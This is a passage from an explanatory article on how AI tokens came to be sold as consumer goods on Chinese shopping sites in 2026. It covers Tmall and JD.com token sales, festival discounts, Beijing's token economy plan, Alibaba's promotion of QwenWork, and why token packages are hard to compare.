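But DoNews gives no unit for the 13.46 yuan figure, and it would be implausibly high as the average price customers paid per million tokens. At that price, 500 trillion tokens a day would cost 6.7 billion yuan, or about 2.5 trillion yuan a year. Alibaba, one of the largest sellers, expected its AI models and applications to reach annualised revenue of just over 10 billion yuan in the June quarter, according to 象先志. The whole market could not plausibly be about 250 times that size. The academy may have averaged list prices or counted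 only certain paid services. Much of the 500 trillion probably earned no revenue, because chatbots such as Qwen are free to use.

The direction of the change is easier to believe than the amount. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in May that prices for models and cloud services would keep rising for one or two years because new servers cost more than twice as much as a year earlier. Alibaba had already announced several increases since March. An average price can also rise without any individual price increase if customers move from small chat models to flagships that can run agents. But Qwen4-Max came out in November at a lower price than its predecessor, and Qwen3.8-Flash costs a fraction of either, so a buyer's bill may rise or fall depending mainly on which model they use.

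## How did AI tokens become goods on Chinese shopping sites?

At the start of 2026, the buyers of AI tokens in China were usually developers and companies, who mostly bought them on the model company's own website. Phone operators were among the first to offer tokens to everyone else, launching monthly packages in May. These packages look like mobile data plans but cost more to supply. Ding Ding, a manager at a China Unicom data subsidiary, told Xinhua that mobile data benefits from economies of scale as more people join a network, while every token uses chip time and electricity and wears down equipment. An operator that oversells tokens has to make customers queue or slow their service.

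On September 2, Zhipu, a Chinese AI company known abroad as Z.ai, became the first large-model developer to open a store on Tmall. It sold the GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers that cost between 118 and 1,078 yuan a month, as China Daily's *Tmall opens AI token services shop* (2026) reports. Programmers could already buy the plan on Zhipu's own site. The middle tier had just risen to 538 yuan a month, from 149 for the previous version, according to Ma's *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions* (2026). Zhipu had made 86.5 percent of its first-half revenue from its API and developer platform, and Tmall, a consumer marketplace, gave it a way to reach individual subscribers.

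Tmall opened its token recharge centre, also called the AI Space Station, the next day. The first suppliers were Alibaba Cloud, Zhipu, MiniMax and Kimi, the AI service of the start-up Moonshot AI. Some later accounts also include DeepSeek. The start-up StepFun, QwenWork and Alibaba's coding tool Qoder joined afterwards. JD.com opened two similar sections at about the same time, one for AI software and one for tokens. Their suppliers included DeepSeek, Zhipu and ByteDance's Volcano Engine. MiniMax opened its own Tmall store on 13 October.

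Tmall's main Double 11 sale began a week later, at 8 pm on 20 October, and included tokens as a category for the first time. The cheapest package cost 24.5 yuan, according to 钛媒体's *双11最贵的一件商品，是24.5元的Token包*. Li's broadcast came 13 days after the sale began.

Si Dengyu, who runs Tmall's consumer electronics business, said that before the shops opened, shoppers had been searching the site for token packages, finding information about them and then leaving to buy from the model company. 钛媒体's *大模型厂商扎堆天猫，Token成了双11爆款* cites this as one reason for the new category.

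### How a purchase works

Shoppers can find several companies' AI token packages by searching for "token" in the Taobao app. The same packages appear under "AI models" in the app's recharge centre, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *阿里云、智谱等大模型入驻天猫，像充话费一样买Token* (2026). The centre also lists phone credit, mobile data and utility bills. The packages include monthly and quarterly plans, coding subscriptions and credit that buyers use up as they go. Buyers pay through Taobao's ordinary checkout.

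The allowance is either added directly to the buyer's account with the model company or delivered as a code that the buyer redeems there. The buyer then uses the model through the company's own website or tools. Taobao sells the right to use the model but never handles any tokens, because the model runs on the company's servers.

A code is easier to give away or resell than a top-up because it isn't tied to an account until someone redeems it. Unofficial sellers have already appeared.

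An official flagship store, such as Zhipu's or MiniMax's, represents the model company directly. An authorised reseller depends on the model company to honour the packages it sells, so a buyer whose code fails may have to deal with both companies.

For individuals, the main attractions seem to be convenience and a discount. *광군제 타오바오서 AI 토큰 거래액 450% 급증* (송, 2026) retells two cases from the Chinese business site 36Kr. A 29-year-old paid 39.8 yuan instead of 59 for a month of a DeepSeek plan and found it hardly different from topping up a phone. A 37-year-old office worker who edits family videos with AI spent more than 200 yuan at once on packages from Alibaba and MiniMax to avoid having to watch the cost for the next few months.

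Heavy users have less reason to switch to shopping sites. Xiang Chengzhi, who runs a small software company in Hangzhou, needs at least 6 billion tokens a month, the amount in 300 QwenWork cards. He told Zhejiang Online (*Token走上电商货架*, 2026) that he uses a monthly developer plan from Volcano Engine, which charges by the request, and that discounts and subsidies keep the cost manageable. He saw the marketplaces as another place to buy and compare prices, and had not stocked up. A developer like him has already connected software to a provider's account, so a package from a shop is useful only if it works with that account and costs less.

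AI services sometimes cost less on shopping sites than on the provider's own site. Wang Daoxing, who heads an AI company in Chongqing, told Xinhua that his firm spends more than 2,000 yuan a month on tokens for software, presentations and promotional images. During the festival it bought a year's worth of monthly memberships for Qwen's standard version because the price was lower than on the official site.

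### How much did the shops sell?

Tmall's most quoted figure is a 450 percent rise in token sales. News reports give the same number but differ on what Tmall compared to calculate it.

| Report | Period measured | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and Baptista | 1 to 20 October | Previous month |
| Xinhua | Start of the sale on 20 October | Previous month |
| 钛媒体 | 20 October | Previous month |
| Zhejiang Online | 20 October | Previous month |

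*Tokens join China's Double 11 for first time* (Wang and Ma, 2026) instead compares 20 October with the day before. The disagreement probably comes from the Chinese term 环比, which means "compared with the preceding period" but doesn't specify whether that period is a day or a month. *第十八个“双11”* (程, 2026) uses the term without explaining it.

The choice matters because shoppers hold back before a sale, so almost any discounted product will sell better on the opening day than on the day before. A comparison with September avoids that problem, but the recharge centre opened only on 3 September, and few people can have known about it then. Tmall has not published the starting figure, so a rise of 450 percent could mean that sales grew from 10,000 yuan to 55,000, or from 10 million to 55 million.

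Token sales on Tmall were more than 700 percent higher from 15 October to 5 November than from 15 September to 5 October, according to Tmall figures that 송 takes from Reuters. The two periods are almost equally long, but the earlier one includes the start of the National Day holiday, when fewer people are at work. The later one includes Li's broadcast, in which he sold 100,000 cards. Those cards could account for much of the increase if Tmall counted orders, but they added only 1,000 yuan if it counted money.

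JD.com's figures have the same weakness. 程 reports that over the whole festival, searches for "Token" on the site rose more than 13-fold and the number of token packages sold rose more than tenfold. JD.com also sold over 50 million "AI products", but that total includes computers, cameras, glasses and voice recorders.

The few absolute sales figures are small. Zhipu's store on JD.com had sold 84 items by about 10 September, and many token listings were still near 100 sales during the festival. A tenfold increase from 84 would be only 840 sales. Searches related to Zhipu's products jumped 40-fold on the first day of its Tmall store, but they are a poor substitute for sales figures because the store had not existed the day before.

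Nobody published a yuan total for token sales when the festival ended. The big platforms mostly stopped publishing their sales for 11 November and reported on brands and product types instead. Syntun estimated sales at general online retailers from 7 to 31 October at 1.03 trillion yuan, up 2.4 percent on the year before. To reach a thousandth of that, token sales would have had to total about 1 billion yuan, or some 37 million QwenWork cards at the full price of 28 yuan. Observers cited by 36Kr also describe token sales as still small beside those of clothing, appliances, food and beauty products.

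Most of the buyers had used AI before, and many used large models regularly and had been paying several providers separately. A Tmall representative told Xinhua that the buyers were mainly individuals and small businesses with a definite use in mind, including households, students and one-person companies.

### The discounts of November

Sellers cut prices sharply around 11 November. DoNews counts at least eight Chinese and foreign companies that changed their prices, allowances or usage limits within about a month. The table combines DoNews's list with the 11 November offers that 钛媒体 reports.

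| Seller | Product | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | Token Plan, three tiers | 74 to 78 percent more credits for the same fee |
| Alibaba Cloud | Token Plan, Pro tier | 312 yuan a month, down from 499 |
| Baidu | First purchase on Qianfan, its model platform | Half price, from 4.9 yuan |
| Baidu | Certain models at night | Up to 80 percent off |
| Tencent Cloud | Pay-per-use on its TokenHub platform | Half price |
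| Tencent Cloud | Use of its Hy4 model in a personal Token Plan | 75 percent off for a limited time |
| Volcano Engine | Coding Plan | About 65 percent off with all discounts combined |
| MiniMax | Three monthly plans | Half price, from 25 yuan |
| Zhipu | Weekly plan | Half price |
| QwenWork | First month of basic membership | Up to 70 percent off |
| Qoder | Monthly plan | 19.9 yuan |

The biggest discounts came with conditions. Baidu's half-price offer was for new customers, QwenWork's covered only the first month, and Baidu's cheapest rates required people to work at night. Alibaba Cloud's larger allowances look more like a change to its regular plans. DoNews says the cost per credit fell by over 40 percent in all four tiers. The Pro fee itself fell by 37.5 percent, so that tier must also have gained credits.

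Alibaba Cloud then added a festival discount that halved the price of its cheapest personal Token Plan, from 39 yuan to 19.5. If the discounted plan carried the new allowance of 20,000 credits, the price of 1,000 credits fell from 3.39 yuan at the start of the festival to 0.98 yuan within days, a drop of 71 percent.

Zhipu's half-price festival offer was for weekly plans. Even at half price, the middle monthly tier would have cost 269 yuan, well above the 149 yuan that the previous version cost, so the discount would not have offset the price rise.

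The QwenWork offer also shows a more typical promotional price for the card Li had sold nine days earlier. 钛媒体 reports a first month at as little as 30 percent of the list price, while 송 reports a 67 percent discount. At those rates, a new user would have paid between 8.4 and 9.2 yuan, roughly 900 times the price in Li's broadcast.

Baidu and Tencent are not among the reported suppliers of Tmall's or JD.com's token sections, so the two companies probably offered their discounts on their own platforms. This gives developers another reason to keep checking the model companies' sites during a shopping festival.

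Shoppers treated the sale like one on household goods. Wang Ning, a 30-year-old in Beijing who spent 200 yuan on tokens, told Wang and Ma that he was now "stocking up on computing power the same way". Su Guoqing, a video maker in Xining, bought a supply because complex scenes and action sequences use more tokens than simple clips.

Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, considers buying tokens in advance reasonable for people who often run out of credits, especially if the package takes a long time to expire. But he warned in Yu and Baptista's report that a prepaid service may be replaced or withdrawn. Models change quickly, and Qwen4-Max came out five days after the festival.

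### AI use sold with computers

More than 70 computers with QwenWork installed, from makers such as Lenovo, Asus and MSI, were due to launch on Tmall for Double 11, according to DoNews' *从“囤纸巾”到“囤Token”，这届双11 Token火爆出圈*. At least three of them appeared in Li's broadcast on 2 November. These came with QwenWork membership as well as the software, so viewers could buy AI use by itself for 0.01 yuan or get it with a laptop.

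The bundle solves a practical problem for computer makers. An "AI computer" can run some models on its own chips, but long documents and complex agent tasks may still need a larger model in a data centre, which someone has to pay to use. Si Dengyu said that without tokens, AI computers and phones are "just a concept". He also expects the bundle to earn manufacturers money beyond the margin on the machine. Some owners who get used to the included service will pay to continue when the free period ends, and Tmall can sell them the renewal.

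JD.com sold similar bundles, and its sales of AI computers and other devices packaged with tokens doubled between the evening of 30 October and 1 November, 송 reports from the company's data. On Alibaba's sites, sales of AI laptops rose more than 300 percent from a year earlier in the first hour of a checkout period. Bundles can bring AI use into many homes, but both figures are for hardware and don't show how many buyers wanted the tokens. Some may have needed a laptop anyway and paid no attention to them.

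Apart from JD.com's bundles with contract phones, selling tokens with phones is still mostly a plan. Si named AI phones and AI computers as the next products to combine with tokens.

JD.com also held an electronics livestream on 2 November, the same day as Li's show. It offered more than ten token packages and gave away over 1 billion tokens in the first hour, according to Zhejiang Online. One billion tokens is the allowance on 50 QwenWork cards, or one two-thousandth of what Li sold. Over two hours, sales of token packages were 20 times those of a month earlier, though the earlier figure was again unpublished. Like Doubao's broadcasts on Douyin, the show ran on the company's own channel.

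### Beijing's token economy plan

On 18 September, Beijing's economy and information technology bureau and its development and reform commission published an action plan for the token economy for 2026 to 2028, the first policy on the subject from any province-level government. Retail sales had already begun, as Tmall's recharge centre had opened two weeks earlier, but the plan covers several things those sales depend on.

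The ten measures in Beijing's plan cover the production, testing and distribution of tokens, as well as agents and services for customers abroad. The plan calls for "token factories", data centres that run models and sell the resulting tokens, so that customers need not rent chips and install models themselves. Beijing will grade these factories on how many models they support, how fast they are, how long users wait for the first token of an answer, how efficiently they use electricity and how much of the input they can serve from cache, according to the extracts in China News Service's *北京制定专项行动方案发展词元经济* (2026). The plan also supports training for software engineers and encourages banks to develop financial products for computing infrastructure and token use.

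Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reports that the capital's first token factory can produce up to 1.4 trillion tokens a day, so it would need about 34 hours to produce the 2 trillion in Li's cards. The factory is a small part of the national supply. The China Center for Information Industry Development, a state research body that 송 cites, put average use in June at over 175 trillion tokens a day. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology gives 500 trillion for the same month, which suggests that the two bodies count different things and that a spring surge alone does not explain the academy's high figure.

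The plan's measures on distribution and quality are the most relevant to people who buy tokens from a shop. It treats token distribution platforms as a new kind of infrastructure. Zhang Jinrui, an official at the economy bureau, said in Beijing Daily's *北京首发词元经济专项行动方案* (2026) that phone operators, large internet platforms and leading model companies could all run them. Operators and internet platforms were already selling token packages by then, but the plan's distribution platforms may also route requests between models, which a shop does not do.

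Zhang's colleague Chen Guangming said that the same model can give answers of vastly different quality depending on the channel a customer uses. The plan therefore supports software companies and independent testers in setting up a platform to evaluate tokens. Chen added that the government would leave prices to the market. The measures encourage testing but do not require shops to include a quality rating or a standard unit in their listings.

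Xinhua's *北京发布“词元经济十条”* (2026) describes the consumer side of the plan, which promotes agents in areas such as business services and daily life. The economy bureau forecasts that the token industry, from production to applications, could exceed 1 trillion yuan during the national five-year plan that ends in 2030. Shop sales of monthly packages would be a small part of this total, which also includes companies' use of AI.

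The city has a separate, non-binding target for energy efficiency. Its five-year plan for the digital economy aims to raise output from 5 million tokens per kilowatt-hour of electricity in 2025 to 20 million by 2030. At the 2025 rate, using up one QwenWork card would take 4 kilowatt-hours, and using up all 100,000 cards would take 400,000 kilowatt-hours. The small model behind QwenWork's standard mode may well use less electricity per token than the city's average.

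## Why did Alibaba sell the card for 0.01 yuan?

At developer prices, 0.01 yuan pays for about one short exchange with Alibaba's flagship model, so the company must have lost money on almost every buyer who used the card. None of the coverage quotes Alibaba on why it chose that price. Chen came closest during the show, but he gave reasons to use QwenWork, not reasons for the discount. He spoke of helping Li's fans with their chores. He also said that AI had moved beyond simple conversation and could now assist with most work, leaving people more time for decisions, according to 东方财富网's *双11不抢口红抢Token* (2026), a reprint from Beijing News.

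Analysts and columnists suggest that Alibaba wanted to attract first-time users, teach the public what an agent does, or show that its shopping sites can sell AI. Alibaba also has a reason to get people used to its own agents, since people may end up leaving much of their shopping to agents.

### A late start in office AI

Alibaba opened QwenWork to the public on 3 August 2026, three months before the broadcast and the same day it released Qwen3.8. Until July the company had three overlapping office agents. QoderWork handled files and programs on the user's own computer, and MuleRun ran tasks in the cloud. Wukong belonged to DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace messaging service, and could use a company's contacts, permissions and customer data. Wukong launched on 17 March, according to Momentum Asia's *Alibaba Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, and Alibaba folded it into QwenWork within five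 months. 象先志 reports that Chen, who had taken over DingTalk in June, led the merger.

The main rivals are WorkBuddy, from the technology company Tencent, and the office service of ByteDance's Doubao. 数智奔流 cites figures from the research firm QuestMobile showing that WorkBuddy had 32.35 million monthly users in September. That was 647 percent more than a quarter earlier, which implies it had about 4.3 million then. Tencent had extended WorkBuddy's free version to 31 August, which probably helped.

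| Service | Company | Monthly users | Month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 382 million | June |
| Qwen app | Alibaba | 167 million | June |
| WorkBuddy | Tencent | 32.35 million | September |
| QwenWork | Alibaba | Not reported | |

The two June figures, also from QuestMobile, appear in 科技头版's *阿里千问开始收费，比豆包便宜好几倍* (2026). They include everyone who asks the chatbots an ordinary question, so WorkBuddy is the closer comparison for QwenWork. 程's *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (2026) reports that Alibaba's latest results describe QwenWork as widely adopted across industries, but it gives no user count.

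Li's sale alone could do little to close the gap. Even if all 100,000 buyers stayed, they would equal 0.3 percent of WorkBuddy's monthly users. If Alibaba wanted users, the sale was probably more useful for testing the method and advertising to viewers who didn't buy than for the buyers it brought in.

### From free milk tea to paid plans

Alibaba had spent far more on new users earlier in the year. Over the Spring Festival holiday it spent 3 billion yuan giving away milk tea and takeaway food to promote the Qwen app. Orders rose tenfold in a day and the app went to the top of the App Store's free chart. Daily users peaked at 73.52 million and then fell back, according to *一年最高1499元，千问上线付费会员，豆包之后又一款国民AI向办公场景要钱* (第一新声, 2026). At the full price of 28 yuan each, Li's 100,000 QwenWork cards were worth 2.8 million yuan, less than a thousandth of what Alibaba spent on the holiday giveaway.

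China's two largest chatbots both introduced paid plans over the summer. Doubao launched plans at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month on 24 June, and the Qwen app followed on 10 August with plans starting at 19 yuan. Neither charges for ordinary questions, and users of both can still try the office functions for free, 南都N视频 reports.

When news of Doubao's charges came out in May, a complaint that Doubao was stupid and still wanted money became a trending topic on the social network Weibo. The app still gained 13.78 million users between May and June. As 科技头版 points out, this shows only that a paid tier didn't drive people away, since ByteDance has not disclosed how many users pay or renew.

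第一新声 attributes the move to the cost of computing. By April, Doubao was processing more than 120 trillion tokens a day, 1,000 times as many as at its launch in 2024. Subscriptions will not cover such costs soon. 科技头版 calculates that Alibaba would take in 31.7 million yuan a month if 1 percent of the Qwen app's 167 million monthly users bought the cheapest plan. That is about 95 million yuan a quarter, less than 1 percent of the latest quarterly loss in the part of Alibaba that includes the app.

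Alibaba had shown at Spring Festival that it could attract a crowd with free drinks, but in November it needed people to think of AI as something with a monthly price. A card marked down from 28 yuan suited that purpose better than a free drink, because the buyer learned what the second month would cost. Even the full price was low compared with those of QwenWork's usual competitors. 第一新声 gives 99 yuan a month as the starting price of WorkBuddy's personal plans in August.

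### Like a sample of face cream

The usual explanation is that the price removed the risk of trying the product. DoNews says Alibaba was obviously not trying to make money directly. People normally have to search for an AI product, download it, register and then decide whether to pay, but Li's viewers could order the card in a few seconds. 数智奔流 compares the card to the small samples that cosmetics brands sell cheaply. A host demonstrates the cream, the customer tries it at home, and the brand hopes to sell a full-size jar later.

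Alibaba sold the card only to new users and allowed one per account. These limits are better evidence for this explanation than anything the company said, because a company that wanted to reward loyal customers or sell as many tokens as possible would not have set them.

But price can't have been the main obstacle, because QwenWork had recently been free to try on better terms. New users got 2,000 credits for registering and could collect another 500 to 2,000 a day by logging in during the first week of the public test. In November, Li brought QwenWork to an audience that mostly hadn't gone looking for it.

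The comparison with cosmetics fails here because Li's viewers already know what a lipstick is for, and a sample only helps them choose a shade. 数智奔流 observes that many of them don't know what an office agent can do or how to phrase a request. A cheap card is of little use to them without a demonstration.

Zhang Yi, chief analyst at the research firm iiMedia, sees teaching as the main motive. In Yicai Global's report, he called the broadcast an "enlightenment movement" for consumers and thought its purpose might matter more than the number of tokens sold. The show's content fits his view, since an experienced user would not have needed the comparison with petrol or the fishing map. Chen's remarks about chores and repetitive work also fit teaching better than any other motive.

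The sales figures are a poor measure of how much viewers learned. Half the cards sold in the first ten minutes, and someone who spends 0.01 yuan on impulse may not have followed the demonstrations. Viewers could also learn what an agent does without ordering anything.

### Can Alibaba's shops sell AI?

The column 数智奔流 takes the choice of Taobao and its best-known host as a sign that Alibaba also wanted to show that its marketplaces could sell tokens. Alibaba could have bought advertisements if it had wanted only to find users for one app. The column contrasts Alibaba, which has marketplaces and wants new goods to sell in them, with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, which had a model and needed somewhere to sell it. The share of Anthropic's revenue that came through Amazon's and Google's cloud marketplaces rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2025.

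Alibaba has not described the broadcast in these terms, but it presented the sale alongside other companies' results. Besides the 450 percent rise in token sales, the data it sent to Global Times showed that searches for Zhipu's brand rose 50-fold in the 48 hours after its Tmall store opened, and that sales of AI subscriptions rose more than 160 percent in a month. If Alibaba had been interested only in QwenWork, it would have had no reason to advertise Zhipu, whose models compete with Qwen.

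Alibaba's shopping business could use a new category. Its customer management revenue, mainly the advertising and service fees that merchants pay on Taobao and Tmall, fell 7 percent from a year earlier in the June quarter and 5 percent in the September quarter. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports both figures and adds that this revenue would have risen 1 percent in the September quarter without a change in how Alibaba accounts for merchant incentives. AI companies competing for customers might buy advertising on the sites as well as sell there, though the category is now too small to affect the total.

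The broadcast had a weakness as a demonstration for those companies. Alibaba owns both QwenWork and the marketplace, so it can accept a loss on one in the hope of benefiting the other. Zhipu or MiniMax would have to pay Li and supply the tokens without that benefit. They would learn more from a broadcast that sold the card for 20 yuan.

### If agents do the shopping

A person who asks an AI agent to buy washing powder may never open a shopping app, and the company that owns the agent can influence where the order goes. ByteDance already earns money this way. 科技头版 reports that when Doubao recommends a hotel, some users can book through Douyin's own merchant service instead of an outside travel site, and hotels pay a fee of about 12 percent on some of these orders. Doubao also links to Douyin's shops, so Alibaba's Taobao may lose purchases that start there.

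In November 2025, Alibaba said it hoped the Qwen app would become the "future AI lifestyle entry point", according to Longport's *Alibaba conference call*. The app now connects to Taobao, the travel service Fliggy, the map service Amap and the payment service Alipay. Management announced in August that 250 million people had tried AI shopping for the first time through the app. That is more than the app's monthly users in June, so the count must be cumulative, and it may well include many people who used the app only once, to order a free milk tea.

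All this is evidence about the Qwen app, but Li sold memberships of QwenWork, a separate service for office work. Nobody quoted in the coverage of the sale links the card to shopping by agents. QwenWork's clearest connection with shopping is a version for merchants that Alibaba released in October. It uses data from merchants' Taobao and Tmall shops to help run those shops, but does not choose goods for buyers. Alibaba may hope that people who come to trust one Qwen product will use the others, but this explanation has the least support of the four.

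A more modest form of the argument is that Alibaba wanted people to get used to working in QwenWork. In late October, Doubao's office service began to offer its business customers outside models, including Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek. 数智奔流 reasons that customers can easily replace a model but find it much harder to change their working habits, so AI companies now care most about where people give their instructions. Someone who gets used to QwenWork will send each new task, and the tokens it uses, to Alibaba. This explanation fits the card well, since a month is long enough to get used to writing a weekly report in QwenWork.

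### Alibaba Token Hub

The publicity's focus on tokens reflects how Alibaba has organised its AI business. On 16 March 2026 it announced Alibaba Token Hub, a division led by Eddie Wu with the stated aim of creating, delivering and applying tokens. It brought together the laboratory that develops the Qwen models, the Bailian platform that sells access to them, the Qwen app, Wukong and an AI innovation unit. In June Alibaba merged its large-model division with another laboratory to form Token Foundry, which also reports directly to Wu and supplies the models for new products.

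象先志 argues that QwenWork's role in Alibaba's strategy is to create demand for tokens, since an agent uses far more of them than a chatbot. A sale that Alibaba can announce as 2 trillion tokens fits that strategy, even though the buyers received credits.

When QwenWork runs a Qwen model, one part of Alibaba supplies another, so the tokens used add nothing to the group's revenue. The only outside income from Li's cards was the 1,000 yuan that buyers paid, plus whatever they spend later. Wu told investors in May that annualised revenue from AI models and applications would pass 30 billion yuan by the end of the year. If all 100,000 buyers later paid 28 yuan a month, they would contribute 33.6 million yuan a year, about a thousandth of that target.

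### What do the company's results show?

Alibaba published its results for July to September on 19 November. The period ended a month before the broadcast, so the figures show the business Alibaba was trying to improve, before the sale could affect it. According to Alibaba's filing, in the June quarter it combined its model laboratories, the Qwen consumer business and QwenWork into a reporting segment called AI Labs and Applications. Its cloud and chip businesses form a separate segment.

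| Segment, July to September 2026 | Revenue | Growth from a year earlier | Adjusted EBITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cloud and Compute Services | 60.97 billion yuan | 53% | 8.84 billion yuan profit |
| AI Labs and Applications | 4.44 billion yuan | 51% | 10.50 billion yuan loss |

Adjusted EBITA measures profit before interest, tax and amortisation. The cloud segment's revenue included 17.92 billion yuan from AI-related products, more than double the figure a year earlier, as in each of the previous 12 quarters. The segment's customers include AI laboratories, carmakers, banks and biotechnology companies. Alibaba therefore profits from selling computing to organisations, but loses heavily on the business that develops its models and offers them to the public.

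AI Labs and Applications lost about 2.37 yuan for each yuan of revenue in the September quarter. Its total loss was three times that of a year earlier, though smaller than the June quarter's 13.9 billion yuan. Alibaba attributed the year-on-year increase to investment in AI capabilities and the cost of running models for the Qwen app. It did not publish separate figures for QwenWork. At the September quarter's rate, the segment loses 2.8 million yuan, the full list value of Li's cards, in about 35 minutes.

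The accounts give less detail on the cost of winning users. In the March quarter, which included Spring Festival, Alibaba had a free cash outflow of 17.3 billion yuan, compared with an inflow of 3.74 billion a year earlier. The company named recruiting Qwen app users as one cause, along with fast delivery and cloud infrastructure, but 科技头版 gives no breakdown.

Alibaba is under some pressure to spend less freely. Yicai's *阿里最新财报* (2026) reports that free cash outflow was 34.47 billion yuan in the September quarter, and that the finance chief, Xu Hong, promised careful AI investment and a return to positive free cash flow as soon as possible. Wu expects that return in the second half of 2028. 定焦One's *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (2026) reports that Alibaba spent heavily on the Qwen app at the start of the year, then from the second quarter concentrated on a few uses with better commercial prospects, including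 office work. A half-hour promotion of an office product fits that approach much better than spending another 3 billion yuan on milk tea.

### The cost of a user who stays

Whether the card was a cheap way to find customers depends on how many of them remain. The calculation is simple:

cost per lasting user = average cost per card ÷ share of buyers who stay

For comparison, 第一新声 reports that Alibaba spent about 144 yuan for each daily user of the Qwen app in the Spring Festival campaign. Suppose that each QwenWork card cost Alibaba its full list price of 28 yuan. The two campaigns would then cost the same per user if about 19 percent of Li's buyers stayed:

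28 ÷ 144 = 0.194

That would be about 19,400 people out of 100,000. Each person who stayed would have cost 560 yuan if 5 percent stayed, or 56 yuan if half did.

The 144 yuan figure is an estimate by the research firm DataEye. It is based on total spending of about 6 billion yuan for the Qwen app, twice the advertised giveaway, and implies about 42 million daily users. Dividing the same 6 billion by the peak of 73.52 million gives 82 yuan. DataEye estimates 84 to 113 yuan for Doubao, so Alibaba seems to have paid more per user than its larger rival.

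The assumption of 28 yuan per card is even weaker, because 28 yuan is a price, not Alibaba's cost of serving a member. Alibaba has not published that cost, and the result is sensitive to it.

| Assumption | Average cost per card | Share who must stay to match 144 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| List price, plus an invented fee of 1 million yuan for Li | 38 yuan | 26% |
| List price | 28 yuan | 19% |
| Every buyer uses half the allowance | 14 yuan | 10% |
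| Full allowance on the small model, with heavy caching, at API prices | 6 yuan | 4% |

Li's fee is unknown. A commission on 1,000 yuan of sales would have been tiny, so he probably received a fixed payment, earned money from the laptops and other devices in the same segment, or accepted the card as part of a wider arrangement with Taobao. If the payment was fixed, the number of buyers matters because the cost would be spread over 100,000 cards.

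A buyer who never activates a card costs Alibaba almost nothing to serve but can't become a lasting user. If half the buyers never start and the other half use everything, the average cost falls to 14 yuan, and the share of all buyers who must become lasting users falls to about 10 percent. That is still 19 percent of the people who tried QwenWork, so unused cards make the promotion cheaper but don't reduce the share of those people Alibaba has to keep. If people activate their cards but use only part of the allowance, Alibaba spends less on each user it might keep. Unlimited use of standard mode, if the card included it, would raise the cost.

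A QwenWork member who keeps renewing may also be worth more to Alibaba than a daily user of the Qwen app, who usually pays nothing. At 28 yuan a month, that member brings in 144 yuan in a little over five months, before the cost of the tokens. Alibaba could reasonably spend more than 144 yuan on such a person, but spending that much on someone who goes back to QwenWork's free plan when the month ends would be a poor bargain for the company.

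## Can a buyer tell what a token package is worth?

Sellers like to compare tokens with mobile data, and Si Dengyu of Tmall wants people to buy them the way they top up a phone. The comparison fits the way people pay for tokens better than it fits the tokens themselves, because a token, as DoNews points out, is not a standard unit like a gigabyte.

Token packages are harder to compare than mobile data plans because each company counts tokens in its own way, and the buyer usually has only the company's count to go by. A customer can compare data plans by price per gigabyte and check the operator's count of data used against the phone's. Data plans differ in speed, and a high-definition film uses more data than a low-definition one, but a gigabyte is the same size on every plan.

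### Two packages at the same price

Suppose two companies each sell a package for 30 yuan. Package A has 40 million tokens and package B has 20 million, so A costs half as much per token. A buyer wants to run the 20-step agent job from the first section, which uses 580,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. The table adds the differences between the packages one at a time.

| What the buyer takes into account | Jobs from A | Jobs from B |
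|---|---|---|
| Only the advertised number of tokens | 67 | 33 |
| A's model splits the same text into 30 percent more tokens | 52 | 33 |
| A's model also needs 30 steps instead of 20 | 25 | 33 |
| B counts a cached token as a tenth of a token and an output token as three | 25 | 152 |

The last row depends on how much of the input is repeated. In this job, 532,000 of the 580,000 input tokens are repeats, so B deducts

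48,000 + 532,000 ÷ 10 + 10,000 × 3 = 131,200 tokens

Package B has half as many tokens as package A but is enough for six times as much work. Credits can make the packages even harder to compare. If package A's 40 million tokens were sold as 1,000 credits and package B's 20 million as 2,000 credits, package B would have more credits despite having fewer tokens.

The packages are invented, but the differences are realistic. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, on eight kinds of text. Between the highest and lowest tokenizers, the number of characters per token differed by about 20 to 50 percent on most kinds of text, and by 100 percent on numbers and emoji. Ma Shenglong, who works for China Mobile in Qinghai, also gave Xinhua a range of 20 to 50 percent. According to Southern Metropolis Daily's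 *当词元成为价值标尺* (2026), the token count varies between models even for a simple sentence like 今天天气很好 ("The weather is lovely today").

The choice of model can matter much more than the tokenizer. Zou, a Hangzhou father who bought the QwenWork card in Li's broadcast, showed a reporter his usage record from Tencent's WorkBuddy. He had asked two models, at about the same time, to collect and analyse more than ten web pages. One task used 5.38 credits and the other 190.32, about 35 times as many, and he thought the results were about equally good. Zhejiang Online's *Token的账，怎么算？* (2026) does not report how many tokens each task used. Much of the gap may come from the models' prices, since the input prices Zou had compared ranged from 1 to 26 yuan per million tokens.

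Packages for the same model can also differ in value, because platforms may use different numbers of tokens for the same task. Wang Yuntao (2026), in *词元该如何定价？*, cites a media test in which several platforms used one model to solve a school puzzle about chickens and rabbits in a cage. Their token counts differed by up to a factor of ten. Wang, an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, attributes this to differences in the platforms' hidden instructions and in how they handle earlier text.

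He also warns that only the provider knows how much input came from the cache. He writes that some providers serve 90 percent of input from the cache but charge as if the share were 10 percent, though he names no company. If input tokens cost 10 yuan per million and cached ones cost 20 percent of that, the customer should pay 2.80 yuan for a million input tokens but would be charged 9.20.

Some packages count calls to a model instead of tokens. In May, China Mobile's Hubei branch sold 18,000 calls for 7.9 yuan a month, while China Telecom sold 10 million tokens for 9.9 yuan, 人民日报 (2026) reports. If each question uses 500 tokens, the Hubei package covers 18,000 questions and China Telecom's covers 20,000. For the 20-step job, which makes 20 calls, the Hubei package would cover 900 jobs, unless it limits the length of a call, and China Telecom's would cover 16. Buyers therefore need to know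 how they will use AI to tell which package is better value.

### Can users check the count?

The provider counts usage whether a service shows its customers tokens or credits. Several research groups have studied whether a customer could detect a false count. Their experiments simulate dishonest providers, so they show what a company could do without being caught, not that Alibaba or any other named company has falsified its counts.

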